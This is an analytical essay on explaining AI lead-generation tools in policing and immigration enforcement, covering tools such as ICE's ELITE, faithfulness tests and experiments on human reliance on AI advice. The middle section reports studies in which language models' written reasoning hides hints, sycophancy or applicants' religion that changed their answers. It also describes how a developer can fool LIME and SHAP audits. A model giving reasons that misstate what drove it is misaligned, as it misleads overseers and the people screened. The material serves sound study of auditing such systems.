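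Official and press accounts of ICE's tool ELITE differ. DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, as reproduced by a third-party viewer, states that the tool was bought from the software company Palantir and went into operation in June 2025. Language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, and officers review the resulting leads. The entry doesn't mention a confidence score. FedScoop, reporting on the inventory's publication, also described a tool that extracts information from "rap sheets and warrants".

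404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported in January 2026 that the tool also maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a confidence score for their current address. ICE was using it to find places where many people it might detain could live. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* attributes these details to a user guide that the outlet obtained and later published in reconstructed form. According to this account, the score draws on data from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies. DHS and Palantir did not respond to Fortune's (2026) questions about how the tool is used.

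The information about the confidence score comes from one outlet's reporting of an internal document, and there is no official account of how the software calculates it. As reported, the score applies to the address, not to whether the person is deportable. An officer could easily forget this when a high number appears next to a name. DHS classified the tool as "not high-impact" partly because officers validate its output. To validate it, they need the record trail, including the source and date of each address, because they can't check an address using only a score of 95.

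### Matching formats to tasks

Most tools will need two or three of these formats. For leads about people, a sensible default is a score for sorting the queue and a record trail in every file, plus a readable model if one performs well enough, or counterfactuals if none does.

| Task | Format | Reason for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which leads to open first | Calibrated score, or bands with their precision | One number is enough to sort a queue, and precision shows how many leads in a band come to nothing |
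| Understanding why a rule or small model flagged a traveller | The rule or scorecard itself | It is complete, and the analyst can recalculate the result |
| Finding which facts a complex model's flag depends on | Counterfactual with a record trail | The counterfactual identifies the decisive facts, and the trail lets the analyst verify them |
| Reviewing a type of lead that recurs | Short sufficient rule | A supervisor can judge the combination of conditions once for many leads |
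| Auditing a model for unsuitable inputs | Feature attributions across many cases | Repeated reliance on an irrelevant or discriminatory input becomes visible |
| Judging how often similar leads prove right | Past cases with all their outcomes | Failures appear next to successes |
| Checking a link between crimes, people or addresses | Record trail or side-by-side comparison | The lead is only as good as the entries that connect the records |
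| Allocating patrols to a forecast area | Score with a few attributes in everyday terms | The commander needs the place, the period and the recent offences, and can seldom use a counterfactual |
| Finding a suspicious object in an image | Heat map next to the original image | The question is where to look |
| Getting through long files or tips | Generated summary with links to the source passages | It saves reading time, and the links let the analyst catch invented details |

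## Checking that an explanation matches the model

Analysts can use an explanation to decide what to verify only if it names the facts the model actually used. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation names those facts, while plausibility is how convincing it sounds to a person. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, "She paid cash and booked late" would sound like a good reason to suspect smuggling even if the model had used the travel agency's code instead.

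Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will take it for the model's reasoning. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who could would already understand the model. The police analysts who tried the SKALA prototype generally considered its explanations accurate but had no way to check.

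An explanation can help analysts make better decisions without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system works. An agency therefore has to test faithfulness on the software itself, separately from any trial with analysts.

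### How explanations go wrong

Different explanation methods can produce different explanations for the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to a neural network trained on records of American defendants. Each record had seven inputs, such as age and number of prior offences. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the input rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so inputs ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other.

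Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had encountered disagreements between explanation methods at work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, practitioners either settled the disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle it. Methods can disagree without any being faulty, because each measures something slightly different. But a supplier can exploit the disagreement by choosing the method whose explanations look most respectable.

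A single method can also give different explanations for the same case, because most programs estimate the shares from random samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and case, each time with a different sample of 100 comparison records. For a neural network trained on a large consumer-credit dataset, the leading factor differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the usual leading factor came first about 96% of the time. Explanations could vary between runs even when the model's confidence in its prediction was high.

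Retraining a model can also change its explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same data with different random seeds and found that the order of importance was unstable for 23% of pairs of inputs. After a routine update, a tool might flag the same traveller for apparently different reasons.

Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem, because one of them can stand in for a characteristic the tool never uses. Suppose a tool adds 20 points to every record from one postcode area. Half of all records come from that area, and everyone in it belongs to an ethnic minority that nobody outside it belongs to. A record from the area scores 10 points above average. If the Shapley calculation varies each input independently, postcode gets all 10 points and ethnicity gets none. If it fills in missing inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones, knowing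 someone's ethnicity reveals their postcode, and each gets 5 points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the two calculations agree only when the inputs are independent.

The split of 10 and 0 matches what the software computed, but an auditor can't tell from it that all the extra points go to one minority. The even split shows the connection but could suggest that the tool reads ethnicity. An auditor therefore also has to compare how often the tool flags each group.

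The problem with counterfactuals is usually selection, because a display has room for only a few of the valid ones. A display that always mentioned payment and never nationality could mislead analysts even if every statement in it were true.

A dishonest developer can hide a biased rule from LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial records, many of which combine facts that would never occur together. The developer can make the software recognise such records and apply a harmless rule to them, while applying the biased rule to real people. The explanation then describes the harmless rule. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) cites earlier research in which both methods failed to detect biased models.

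Ordinary data preparation can also change an explanation. Patel kept an income-prediction model fixed but grouped the ages in its input into a few bands. Depending on the grouping, the predicted class changed in only 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 test cases. But in 45% to 94% of the test cases, the predicted class stayed the same while the share that SHAP attributed to age changed a lot.

### When a language model gives the reasons

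Researchers have planted hints in questions to test whether language models' stated reasons match what determined their answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Some versions included a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

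Models acknowledged hints that play on their tendency to agree with people only 53.9% of the time. This is particularly relevant to investigators because if an analyst tells an assistant whom they suspect, the assistant may agree and give reasons that seem independent of the analyst's suspicion.

Using a keyword search, Young also found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their intermediate reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, the part an analyst would normally read. These rates are rough, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

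Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied decisions that more closely resemble screening. They had seven models from 2025 assess job, loan and university applications, and varied one detail at a time. In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision. The model cited the same debt-to-income ratio for both decisions, but treated it as an insurmountable problem in one and as acceptable in the other.

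Across 2,500 loan applications, this model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of cases where the decision flipped. An analyst reading one explanation at a time would not notice a difference this small, but it could affect thousands of people in a large screening system.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An assistant that reconstructs a route from ten bookings may depend on its written steps. Labelling a tip "urgent" probably takes much less reasoning, so the reasons given for the label deserve less confidence.

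### Repeat runs

An agency should start with repeat runs, because the other checks are hard to interpret if the explanation keeps changing. The developer explains the same record several times with the same model and settings, varying only the random samples. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures consistency as the average rank correlation between all pairs of runs:

Consistency = 2 / [R(R − 1)] × Σ ρ(ξₐ, ξ_b), over all pairs of runs a < b

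R is the number of runs, ξₐ is the set of shares from run a, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two runs put the inputs in the same order. This average can look reassuring when the main reason has changed. If two runs rank ten inputs identically except that the top two swap places, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (10 × 99) ≈ 0.988

The developer should therefore also count how often the facts on the analyst's screen change. An explanation fails if they change often enough to send the analyst to different parts of the file. There is no natural threshold, but an agency might require the leading fact to stay the same in at least 95% of pairs. The developer may not need many repeat runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that stability estimates for LIME and SHAP depended little on the number of runs, though estimates from only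 five runs deviated mildly on one dataset.

Repeated runs also show how large a difference between two explanations must be to be meaningful. Patel found that in four of six comparisons, regrouping ages changed LIME's attributions no more than rerunning LIME did. LIME's measure of local fit barely changed even when the attributions did, so a supplier that reports only a good fit has not ruled out unstable attributions.

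Passing this check is not enough, because a display that gave "paid cash" as the reason for every flag would be perfectly stable. Hwang and colleagues found that condensing the comparison records into a few typical ones made repeated runs agree much better, but often moved the explanations further from those calculated with the full data.

### Removing the facts named as important

If an explanation names the right facts, removing them should change the score. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures of this:

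Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the named facts)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(the named facts only)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency close to zero. In the invented airline model, replacing the flagged passenger's cash payment with a card payment lowers her score from 30 to 6, so an explanation that names cash passes easily. The developer should repeat this test for several hundred leads and compare the results with those from removing the same number of facts at random. The explanations fail if removing the facts they name lowers the scores no more than removing random ones.

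Correlated inputs can make a good explanation fail a test that removes the inputs it names. Suppose a tool flags a record if either the postcode or the police station code points to a particular district. When both do, removing only one leaves the flag in place, although both matter, so the developer has to remove related inputs together. Replacing the removed values can also create records unlike any in the training data. Retraining the model without the facts named in the explanation avoids this problem, but it requires access to the training process and tests a different model.

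A similar check works for written reasons. *Position* (2026) describes a test that alters the factors presented as decisive in a language model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes a test that inserts a mistake into the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably didn't determine it.

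These tests can miss an influence that is absent from the model's stated reasoning. To find one, Arcuschin and colleagues made two versions of each application that differed in one detail, and counted how many decisions flipped in each direction. They reported a hidden bias when the two counts differed by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cited the detail in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. An agency could test tips or case summaries the same way, for example by changing only a name that suggests the person's ethnicity.

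### Planting a feature of known effect

Krishna and colleagues point out that usually nobody knows the true importance of each input, so there is nothing to compare an explanation with. A developer can get around this by building a test copy of the tool with a known flaw. The copy might add 40 points to every record entered by police station 17, and receive a column of random numbers that it ignores.

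The explanation fails the test if it omits station 17 from the main reasons for records that exceeded the cut-off only because of those 40 points. It also fails if it attributes a noticeable share of the score to the random numbers. In a harder version, the tester plants the effect in one of two correlated inputs and checks whether the explanation attributes it to the wrong one.

A method that finds one simple planted effect may still miss others in the live model, and a dishonest supplier can provide a test copy whose explanations are accurate when the live system's are not. The agency should therefore also send the live system pairs of realistic records that differ in one fact and compare the scores. This check doesn't rely on the supplier's explanation method.

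### Agreement with the real model

Some tools explain a complex model through a simpler one that imitates it. Suppliers may then report how often the two agree, but this figure is misleading when leads are rare. Suppose the complex model flags 100 of 10,000 areas. A simpler model that flags none would agree with it on the other 9,900, or 99% of the time, but couldn't explain any of the 100 leads.

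Recall and precision are more useful. Recall here is the share of the real model's flags that the stand-in also raises, and precision is the share of the stand-in's flags that the real model also raises.

The SKALA study shows how hard it can be to build a good substitute model. Beer and colleagues trained a substitute for the burglary model on historical data and the labels that the burglary model had assigned. They kept 10 of its 120 input features and merged two risk levels into one. In some regions the substitute found only a quarter of the areas at risk, with a precision of about 0.63. In others it found just over half, but with a precision of 0.22.

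The table applies these rates to the invented 10,000 areas.

| Stand-in | Real flags reproduced | Extra flags | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 of 100 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Recall 0.25, precision 0.63 | 25 of 100 | 15 | 99.1% |
| Recall 0.51, precision 0.22 | 51 of 100 | 181 | 97.7% |

The stand-in that reproduces the most leads ranks last on overall agreement. A stand-in with a recall of 0.25 would leave 75 of the 100 leads without a valid explanation, because it does not classify those areas as at risk. Beer and colleagues considered their stand-in good enough for observing how analysts would respond to an explanation tool, which was their purpose, but it would be a poor basis for explaining real forecasts.

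An agency should ask for the stand-in model's recall and precision separately for each region or type of lead. The stand-in fails if it misses more of the real model's leads than the agency can leave unexplained. When the two models disagree about a lead, the display should show that no explanation is available.

Even perfect agreement between a stand-in and the model would not prove that the stand-in gives the right reasons. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the American data she discusses. A stand-in could imitate this model quite accurately with a rule based on race, and the software would then wrongly report that the model had flagged someone for being black.

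Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American bail and parole decisions. ProPublica's journalists built a simple imitation of the score that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may have depended only on other facts correlated with race. Developers should therefore also run the removal check on the real model.

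### Should the model be readable in the first place?

Rudin recommends using models that people can read directly for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched a complex model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is right 90% of the time, users cannot tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. That conclusion is slightly too pessimistic for lead-generation tools, because software can check for each lead whether the simpler explanation gives the same result as the model. But software cannot easily detect when the two reach that result for different reasons.

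A readable model also lets users see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current offence is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. An analyst with a scorecard that contains only payment method and booking time can see that it does not consider circumstances such as a sick mother.

Short models also leave less room for typing errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistyped 1% of them at random, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one mistake:

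1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

As evidence that simple models can compete, Rudin offers three rules produced by CORELS, a machine-learning program. They predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. But as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison does not show that three rules can match the best machine-learning model on rich police data.

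Rudin answers the objection that complex models are more accurate by arguing that the difference is often small for structured data with meaningful inputs. Rudin reports that different methods were within 1% of each other on a project to predict failures in New York's power grid. But a 1% difference is large when the events being predicted are rare. In the earlier passenger example, precision rose from 7.4% to about 44% while overall accuracy rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. General accuracy figures are therefore not enough to settle the question. Rudin's proposal to make developers of unreadable models report how accurate readable ones are would help.

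Her argument is weaker for images and text. She accepts that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, brings major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. Nobody can write a useful scorecard for the pixels of a face. An unfaithful explanation may do less harm in face matching, because the analyst can compare the two photographs directly. Text is harder, because to check a summary of a long file the analyst has to read the file, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

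Jacovi and Goldberg add that developers must test any claim that a model is inherently interpretable. Researchers once made this claim about attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set how much each word counts, but later studies cast doubt on whether these weights show how the model reached its output. A model marketed as interpretable should therefore go through the same checks.

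The last objection concerns secrecy. Companies earn money from models that competitors can't copy, and Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that they then make public. She also argues that if people can game a published model, it is usually badly designed, which is more convincing for credit scores than for smuggling. But a model can be readable to analysts without being public. Every analyst would then know the rule, so the agency would have to accept a greater risk of leaks and replace the criteria after any leak.

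## What explanations do to decisions in controlled experiments

An explanation can accurately describe how the model works and still make people's decisions worse. There are two rival accounts of how explanations affect the people who read them. In the verification account, people can check the reasons and so find the software's mistakes. In the persuasion account, reasons make the software look competent, and people agree with it more readily whatever the reasons are. Most of the relevant experiments used online workers and tasks such as judging reviews, pricing flats or solving mazes, so the results apply to police work only by analogy.

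### What each account predicts

Both accounts predict that people who see an explanation will follow the tool's correct suggestions at least as often as people who don't. They differ over wrong suggestions, which people should follow less often if they check the reasons and more often if the reasons merely persuade them.

For a yes-or-no decision, the effect on accuracy is:

Change in accuracy = p × Δr − (1 − p) × Δw

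Here p is the share of the tool's suggestions that are right, and Δr and Δw are the changes in how often people follow right and wrong suggestions, respectively. Suppose one explanation makes people follow both right and wrong suggestions 10 percentage points more often. Another lets them check the suggestions, so they follow right ones 5 points more often and wrong ones 10 points less often.

| Explanation | Right suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions followed | Accuracy if the tool is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 7.4% of the time |
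|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades | +10 points | +10 points | +6 points | −8.5 points |
| Allows checking | +5 points | −10 points | +6 points | +9.6 points |

With a tool that is right 80% of the time, both explanations raise accuracy by 6 points, so overall accuracy alone cannot show whether an explanation helped people check the tool's leads or persuaded them to agree. The difference matters a great deal for the invented passenger-screening tool, because only 7.4% of its leads are right and almost all the extra agreement from persuasion would be with wrong ones.

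Many early experiments had this weakness. In one, people working alone recognised fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time, while the software recognised them 87.0% of the time. People who saw the software's advice and explanations scored 74.6%, much better than people without help, but they would have done better by copying all of the software's answers.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the software was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the software's answer with a confidence score, and some saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced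 the answer, as calculated by LIME, or phrases that a researcher had picked out. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the software 84%. People who saw the software's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and accuracy was 88% when highlights explaining the answer were added. The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two tasks either.

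The small overall change combined two opposite effects. People who saw an explanation for the software's answer did better when the answer was right and, on the beer reviews and logic questions, worse when it was wrong. The persuasion account predicts this pattern. The evidence about wrong answers is limited, though, because the software made only eight mistakes on the 50 beer reviews and seven on the 20 logic questions.

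The result was the opposite for book reviews. When the software was wrong, people who saw its explanation did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were obvious to most people, who may then have learned to trust the software less. So explanations do not always persuade people, but the errors may have to be blatant before people resist them.

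The researchers also tried an explanation that highlighted the evidence for the other answer as well when the software's confidence was low. People agreed less often with these low-confidence suggestions, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding a better one. On the logic questions, 63% of the people who saw this explanation rated the software's help as useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only a confidence score, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

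These results are several years old, and the software was a small language model by today's standards. Word highlights are also a poor way to justify a judgement about a whole review. But many police tools still make the same kind of prediction and give the same kind of explanation.

### Readable models and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a model is easier to check when people can read it in full. Across four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which in its shortest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

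People who saw the short formula guessed the model's predictions better, but on ordinary flats they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw a longer model with its workings hidden. This counts against the idea that explanations persuade people to follow a model. The model was more accurate than the people on those flats, so people lost accuracy whenever they adjusted its estimates.

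The experiments tested error detection with a flat that had one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it valued every bathroom equally. In the first experiment, people who saw the formula corrected the price less than those who didn't, even though the formula gave them what they needed to notice the error. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

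Neither account of explanations predicts this combination. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the flat. In a third experiment, which asked people for their own estimates before introducing the model, those who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model. In a fourth, participants who saw a red warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

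This complicates Rudin's case for readable models. An analyst can see from a scorecard that it leaves out a passenger's family circumstances, but an analyst busy adding up its points may overlook a remark in the booking about a medical emergency. A developer could add a warning for bookings that look unlike those the model learned from. The experiments tested only a few unusual flats and a simple pricing formula, so it is unclear how large the problem would be with a four-line scorecard.

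### When checking takes less effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose how much to check an AI's suggestion. Checking takes time and effort, while accepting the suggestion takes almost none. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to read it. An explanation should therefore help most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

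Researchers had 731 online workers find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In the first study, 340 people solved mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Without explanations, they accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted route made no difference on easy mazes and no clear difference on medium ones, but it reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard. The estimated reduction was 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76) on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points.

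The other studies varied the effort and the reward:

- A route written out as "left, up, right" was no better than no explanation, although it contained the same information as the highlighted one.
- When the display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.
- People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.
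- In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations for hard mazes, and on explanations that were easy to read.

This is good evidence that explanations can do more than persuade. It may also explain why many earlier results were disappointing, since highlighting words in a short review hardly makes it quicker to read.

But the maze was an unusually favourable test, because every wrong answer came with an explanation that people could see was wrong without any expertise. This is rarely true of wrong leads. Most have true explanations, so an analyst who checks the explanation will find no error in it.

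The payment result is also relevant to police agencies. An analyst with 400 flags to clear in a shift loses time by checking each one, and may gain nothing if nobody records whether the decision was right. Analysts may then not use even a display that makes checking easier.

### What doctors looked at

Experts might use explanations better than online workers do, particularly when a mistake could kill someone. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues had 19 intensive-care doctors treat a mannequin with sepsis in a hospital simulation suite. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a fictional AI's recommended doses and could revise their choices. Some recommendations were deliberately dangerous. A large screen showed four explanations next to each recommendation, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where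 the doctors looked.

The doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of this difference came from looks at the recommendation. They looked at each explanation about 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, which was not a clear difference. The doctors apparently noticed that something was wrong, but there was no sign that they used the explanations to find out what.

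The doctors' final doses of the blood-pressure drug were on average much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones. For fluid, the distances were about the same. The doctors plausibly checked the recommended dose against their own knowledge of the patient, which they could do without an explanation from the software.

The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that asking users for their opinions is not enough to evaluate an explanation.

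The study cannot show whether explanations help doctors. The sample was too small to detect a modest difference in attention, and the researchers could not measure how explanations affected doses because they had no comparison group that saw no explanations. More importantly, each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even a doctor who studied them closely could not have used them to identify unsafe advice.

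### Reasons and sources from language models

Language models usually give supporting details without being asked, so the newer question is how explanations in fluent prose affect people's decisions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants treated contradictions as a warning sign and looked for sources to check the details.

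The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with access to prepared responses from a fictional assistant. They varied whether the assistant's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Each participant saw every combination.

People who saw explanations relied more on both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found with highlights and short arguments. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People who saw either explanations or sources were more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

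Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation. This suggests that people read the reasons and take obvious flaws in them into account. However, there were only three such explanations, and the researchers did not assign them to questions at random, so other differences between the questions could have contributed.

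For a software assistant that summarises police files, these results favour links to the original documents over more elaborate reasons. They also imply that a supplier could do harm by removing contradictions from generated text without making the underlying answer more accurate. But Kim and colleagues used questions with known answers, whereas an analyst who follows a link to a witness statement can confirm only what the witness said, not whether it was true.

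### What the reviews add

Results from individual experiments depend heavily on the task, so averages are useful. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two working alone. The standardised difference was −0.23, about a quarter of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

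That review covered mostly older prediction software. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, so more capable software has not removed this problem.

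The newer review also contains the most favourable general evidence for explanations. People gained more from AI, relative to working alone, in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Both accounts are consistent with this result. In decision tasks the AI alone was clearly better than people alone, so anything that increased agreement with it would also have increased accuracy. The comparison is also between different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways. The reviewers treat the finding as a hypothesis for future experiments.

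The review's method is also open to question. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system's results mostly matched the first's, but both could contain the same errors.

It also found that online crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants, so results from experiments with mazes and flat prices may not apply unchanged to trained analysts. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. A screening tool and an analyst would divide the work this way if the tool sorted bookings and the analyst contacted the travel agency, but not if the analyst re-estimated the tool's score from the same fields.

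### Overseers and discriminatory advice

The AI Act relies on human overseers partly to protect people's fundamental rights. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether overseers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In the experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair.

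The professionals were equally likely to follow the AI's advice whether or not the AI was discriminatory, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice 55% of the time in both cases, so they often departed from it. A police force that cites a high rejection rate as proof of effective oversight would therefore need to show that its analysts reject the leads they should.

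In a study by the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI led to decisions with less gender bias but no less bias by nationality, and participants' own prejudices still affected the outcome. In later interviews, according to the European Commission, participants put their company's interests before fairness, which indicated a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation. The EU Policy Lab concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

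The groups differed in how fair the AI's advice was, so the experiment is evidence about oversight in general, not about any form of explanation. A better explanation of each recommendation probably would not have solved the problem, since a single explanation cannot show a pattern across many applicants.

Telling people about the pattern may not be enough either. A policy brief by ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, describes an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants received advice from a biased algorithm. More of them could identify the bias after reading a simple explanation of how the algorithm worked, but their decisions were no better on average. People can know that advice is biased without knowing what the correct decision would have been. In an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers reported a similar result, with people failing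 to learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. They also mention cases where oversight works, including child-welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's mistakes.

### Does the explanation let the user verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that these results are mixed because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the suggestion. A proposed route through a maze, for example, is quick to check even though solving the maze is slow. Similarly, a reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a reliable encyclopaedia. But highlighting the enthusiastic sentences in a film review does not show whether the reviewer liked the film, because the review may end in disappointment.

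As evidence, they list 29 combinations of study and task, and judge whether the explanation in each allowed verification. They count a result as a success if people and AI together did better than either alone.

| Explanation allowed verification? | Combinations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | The team did not beat both partners |
| No | 3 | The team beat both, but answers with confidence scores worked as well |
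| Yes | 5 | The team beat both |

The failures include tasks close to police work, such as predicting reoffending and detecting fraud. The perfect fit between checkability and success warrants some caution, because Fok and Weld classified the studies after they were published, and it is easier to see that an explanation was checkable once one knows it worked. The list also includes only five successes and dates from 2023, before most of the research on language-model assistants.

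The later experiment with language-model answers supports the theory, because sources helped people reject wrong answers, while fluent reasons did not. The maze experiments are among the five successes in the table, but they also show that a checkable explanation does not always help. The written route allowed the same verification as the highlighted one but took too much work to check to be helpful. On easy mazes, people gained nothing even from a route they could check at a glance. Fok and Weld allow for this by considering how far an explanation allows verification and how much effort that takes.

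Other results fit this account less well. Word highlights helped people catch mistakes about book reviews, though the highlights did not let them verify the answer. The warning about unusual flats did not show that the model's price was wrong, but it improved people's estimates by directing attention to a fact that the model handled badly. So an explanation may also help by showing people when to be suspicious. Fok and Weld accept that this can happen when an explanation reveals a glaring flaw, but expect it to be rare. The software may be wrong for a believable reason. It may also be right for a bad reason, in which case a person who rejects the reason will also reject the right answer.

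Fok and Weld's test of success, that an analyst and a tool together outperform both the analyst alone and the tool alone, is arguably too strict for policing. Law and good sense require a person to review a lead, so an agency cannot choose to use the tool alone. An explanation would be worth having if it helped analysts drop more innocent people, even if the combination failed that test. Fok and Weld acknowledge that explanations may have other uses where the law requires human judgement. But explanations that merely increase agreement with the tool would still not be worth having, since they would make analysts pursue more wrong leads.

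The paper's most surprising claim is that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. This is correct for the maze, where a valid route proves that the exit is right even if the software found it by some other method. But the explanation for a lead almost never proves the conclusion. It can only direct the analyst to facts worth checking, and an unfaithful explanation directs the analyst to the wrong ones.

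### Leads whose truth comes late or never

Like the highlighted route through the maze, explanations for some leads let an analyst verify them almost at once. If software links two people through a phone number, the analyst can open both records to see whether the number matches and who else used it. If it reports a contradiction between two statements, links to the passages let the analyst read them side by side.

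Face matching is only partly like this. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits where the task is to find the nearest one. They expect that showing a route to the suggested exit would not help, because the person would still have to compare it with the routes to the other two. Similarly, showing why the top candidate resembles a suspect does not establish that the next candidate resembles the suspect less, so a useful explanation would show several candidates.

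Predictions about behaviour are harder to check. Customs officers find out whether a passenger is carrying drugs only after they search the luggage, and they usually learn nothing about the passengers whom analysts cleared. Risk ratings such as those from Spain's VioGén system are hard to check because police protection can change the outcome. Outcomes in both cases also depend on facts available to neither the software nor the analyst.

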